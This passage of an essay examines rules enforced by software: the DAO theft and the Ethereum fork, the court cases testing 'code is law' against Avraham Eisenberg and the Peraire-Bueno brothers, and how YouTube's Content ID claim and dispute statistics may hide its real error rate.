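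An open letter soon appeared from someone claiming to be the attacker, though nobody could confirm it. The writer said he had studied the code, found a feature that rewarded withdrawals with extra ether, and used it. He called the money rightfully his and threatened to sue anyone who took it away. He had an argument, because the fund's terms stated that the code took priority over any description of it in words. Under those terms, the investors had agreed to whatever the program did, including his withdrawals.

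Another rule in the code prevented the attacker from spending the money for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write a new version of the network's software that moved the ether to a contract where investors could collect refunds. On July 20 most of the people running the network adopted it. A minority refused, arguing that a ledger was worthless if a majority could edit it, and kept running the old version. This split the network into two ledgers, each with its own currency. The attacker kept the money on the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic.

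Nobody blocked or punished this theft, but the people who ran the substrate undid it. They could do this because they lived outside the substrate and could each choose which software to run, whereas the inhabitants of Yudkowsky's solar system would have to ask the old Sysop for a new one. Most victims of a faulty contract could not expect such a rescue. The DAO held about a seventh of all ether, so nearly everybody had a reason to care. Smaller sums have sometimes been enough on smaller networks. After a later theft, Gnosis Chain's users changed its ledger to recover $9 million.

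### "Code is law" as a defense

Defenders of the DAO attacker turned Lessig's slogan "code is law" into the claim that people may do anything a blockchain program lets them do. Two American prosecutions have since tested that claim in court.

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a set of programs that let people borrow against their holdings. He traded with himself to push up the price of Mango's token, MNGO. The programs then valued his holdings at the inflated price and lent him the money, which he did not intend to repay. Eisenberg called this a "successful and legal trading strategy". In 2024 a jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation.

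Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict on May 23, 2025. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that prosecutors had not tied the trading closely enough to New York, where they brought the case, and had not proved the false statement needed for wire fraud. On the second point, Mango had no terms of service, and nothing at the trial showed that users had to promise repayment. It had only a button labelled "borrow", which the judge thought could as easily have been labelled "access collateral". Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral either, because the program calculated its value itself.

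Prosecutors appealed in December 2025, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They argue that to borrow means to intend to repay, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They add that the program was no different from the software a bank uses to approve loans, since people controlled it and could pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's trades. This description of Mango seems right to me, and a man who tricked a bank's software would have trouble persuading a court that the bank had consented.

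The second case concerned Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at MIT. In April 2023 they made $25 million in about 12 seconds at the expense of traders on Ethereum. The traders used bots that look for pending purchases and buy the same coins first, to resell them at a profit. DL News' *Court dispatch* describes how the brothers set up more than a dozen validators, the computers that add new batches of transactions to the ledger, and waited until one was due to add a batch. They proposed a purchase as bait, and the bots spent $25 million on coins that hardly anyone else wanted. The brothers used an invalid signature to make MEV-Boost, a widely used program, reveal the batch before it was final. They replaced their purchase with a sale, took the money and left the bots with the coins.

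Ethereum automatically penalizes a validator that submits an invalid signature, and the brothers paid the penalty. At a hearing in early 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke asked whether the penalty operated like a rule. Their lawyer answered that it was merely a "disincentive". He was treating the penalty as a price, as the parents in Haifa treated their fine. A court can usually tell a fine from a price by reading the statute, but a program that deducts money includes no reason for the deduction. Prosecutors pointed out that MEV-Boost's specifications described a system meant to stop validators from changing a batch, and that its makers fixed the bug within 24 hours.

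A jury could not agree on a verdict in November 2025, and on November 16, 2026 Clarke acquitted both brothers. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she found that their transactions involved no misrepresentation and did not take place "on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". She said she was not deciding whether they had behaved morally or had broken a law they were not charged under.

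Both judges asked whether the defendants had lied, as wire fraud requires. Neither held that code is law, and a different charge might have led to a different outcome. Subramanian also refused to extend the argument beyond Mango. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that what Mango's software permitted had no bearing on whether Eisenberg had unlawfully moved the price of MNGO on other exchanges.

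But in both cases the lack of a written rule helped the defense. A burglar who finds a door unlocked is still a burglar, because the law against burglary exists separately from the lock. If a system's only rules are what its software blocks, then anything the software fails to block is permitted, and nobody can be certain whether an unexpected result is a flaw or a feature. The builders of a block can easily fix this by writing down what it is for, as CCP Games did when it told players that escaping the police was cheating.

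### YouTube's Content ID

Copyright filters are based on such a rule, since copyright law existed long before the software and defines what the filters are meant to stop, but the software cannot apply that law.

Film studios and record companies supply YouTube's Content ID system with reference copies of their works. The software reduces each copy to a fingerprint, a compact description of its sound or pictures that still matches after small changes, and compares every upload with the collection. When it finds a match, it makes a claim on the video and, depending on what the copyright owner has chosen in advance, blocks the video, gives the owner the advertising money it earns, or just collects figures on who watches it.

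TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that owners choose the money in more than 90 percent of cases. So although the system could block nearly everything it recognizes, it mostly leaves videos up and changes who profits from them, which is close to Dank's solution for the poisonous flowers. YouTube requires partners to show that they need such a tool and can manage it, and reported in 2022 that a little over 9,000 had access. Other people have to find copies with weaker tools or fill in a form.

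Content ID can go wrong even if every match is correct. It recognizes a piece of music, but a match doesn't establish that the person who supplied the reference file owns it. A pianist's own recording of Bach can resemble a record company's recording of the same piece, although nobody owns Bach's music. YouTube warns that flawed ownership data can affect lawful expression. A fingerprint also can't show whether copyright law allows a critic's use of ten seconds of a film.

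Content ID made 2.2 billion claims in 2024, nearly all of them automated. Uploaders disputed 0.54 percent of the automated claims and 1.13 percent of the manual ones, and more than 65 percent of the disputes ended in the uploader's favor. Uploaders therefore won nearly 8 million of about 12 million disputes, overturning about 0.35 percent of all claims.

That percentage would be the error rate only if everyone with a good reason to dispute a claim did so. If *e* is the share of claims that are wrong and *q* is the share of wrongly claimed uploaders who dispute and win, then the share of claims that uploaders overturn is

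*e* × *q*.

If *q* is one in ten, the 0.35 percent becomes an error rate of 3.5 percent, or 77 million mistaken claims in a year. Nobody outside YouTube knows *q*, but there are good reasons to think it is well below one. Many uploaders don't know copyright law. Others earn nothing from their videos, so they lose no money when a record company puts advertisements on them. Someone who loses a few dollars may decide that disputing the claim isn't worth the trouble, and someone who depends on YouTube for a living may fear losing the channel if a dispute turns into a formal legal complaint.

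The figures for wins can also mislead in the other direction. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a dispute counts as a win for the uploader if the claimant releases the claim or doesn't respond within 30 days. Some of those claims may have been correct but not worth defending. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report* doubts that an uploader who has had to wait 30 days has really won. Few people will still watch a video about last night's election a month later, for example.

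An uploader who loses the first round can appeal, and the claimant must then either drop the claim or file a formal removal request. In 2025 uploaders won 75 percent of these appeals. If the claimant does file, the uploader can send a counter-notice, and YouTube restores the video unless the claimant goes to court. Only 10,698 claims reached this stage in 2025, and fewer than 1 percent of them led to a lawsuit. Most people give up sooner. In early 2021 uploaders answered fewer than 9 percent of removals with a counter-notice, according to *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, a summary of the company's figures.

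Before such filters existed, a copyright owner who objected to a video had to find it and complain, or the video stayed up. With Content ID, the claim takes effect automatically and the uploader has to object. A system that blocked more serious acts would probably shift the burden in the same way, and its designers could not take few complaints as proof that it made few mistakes.
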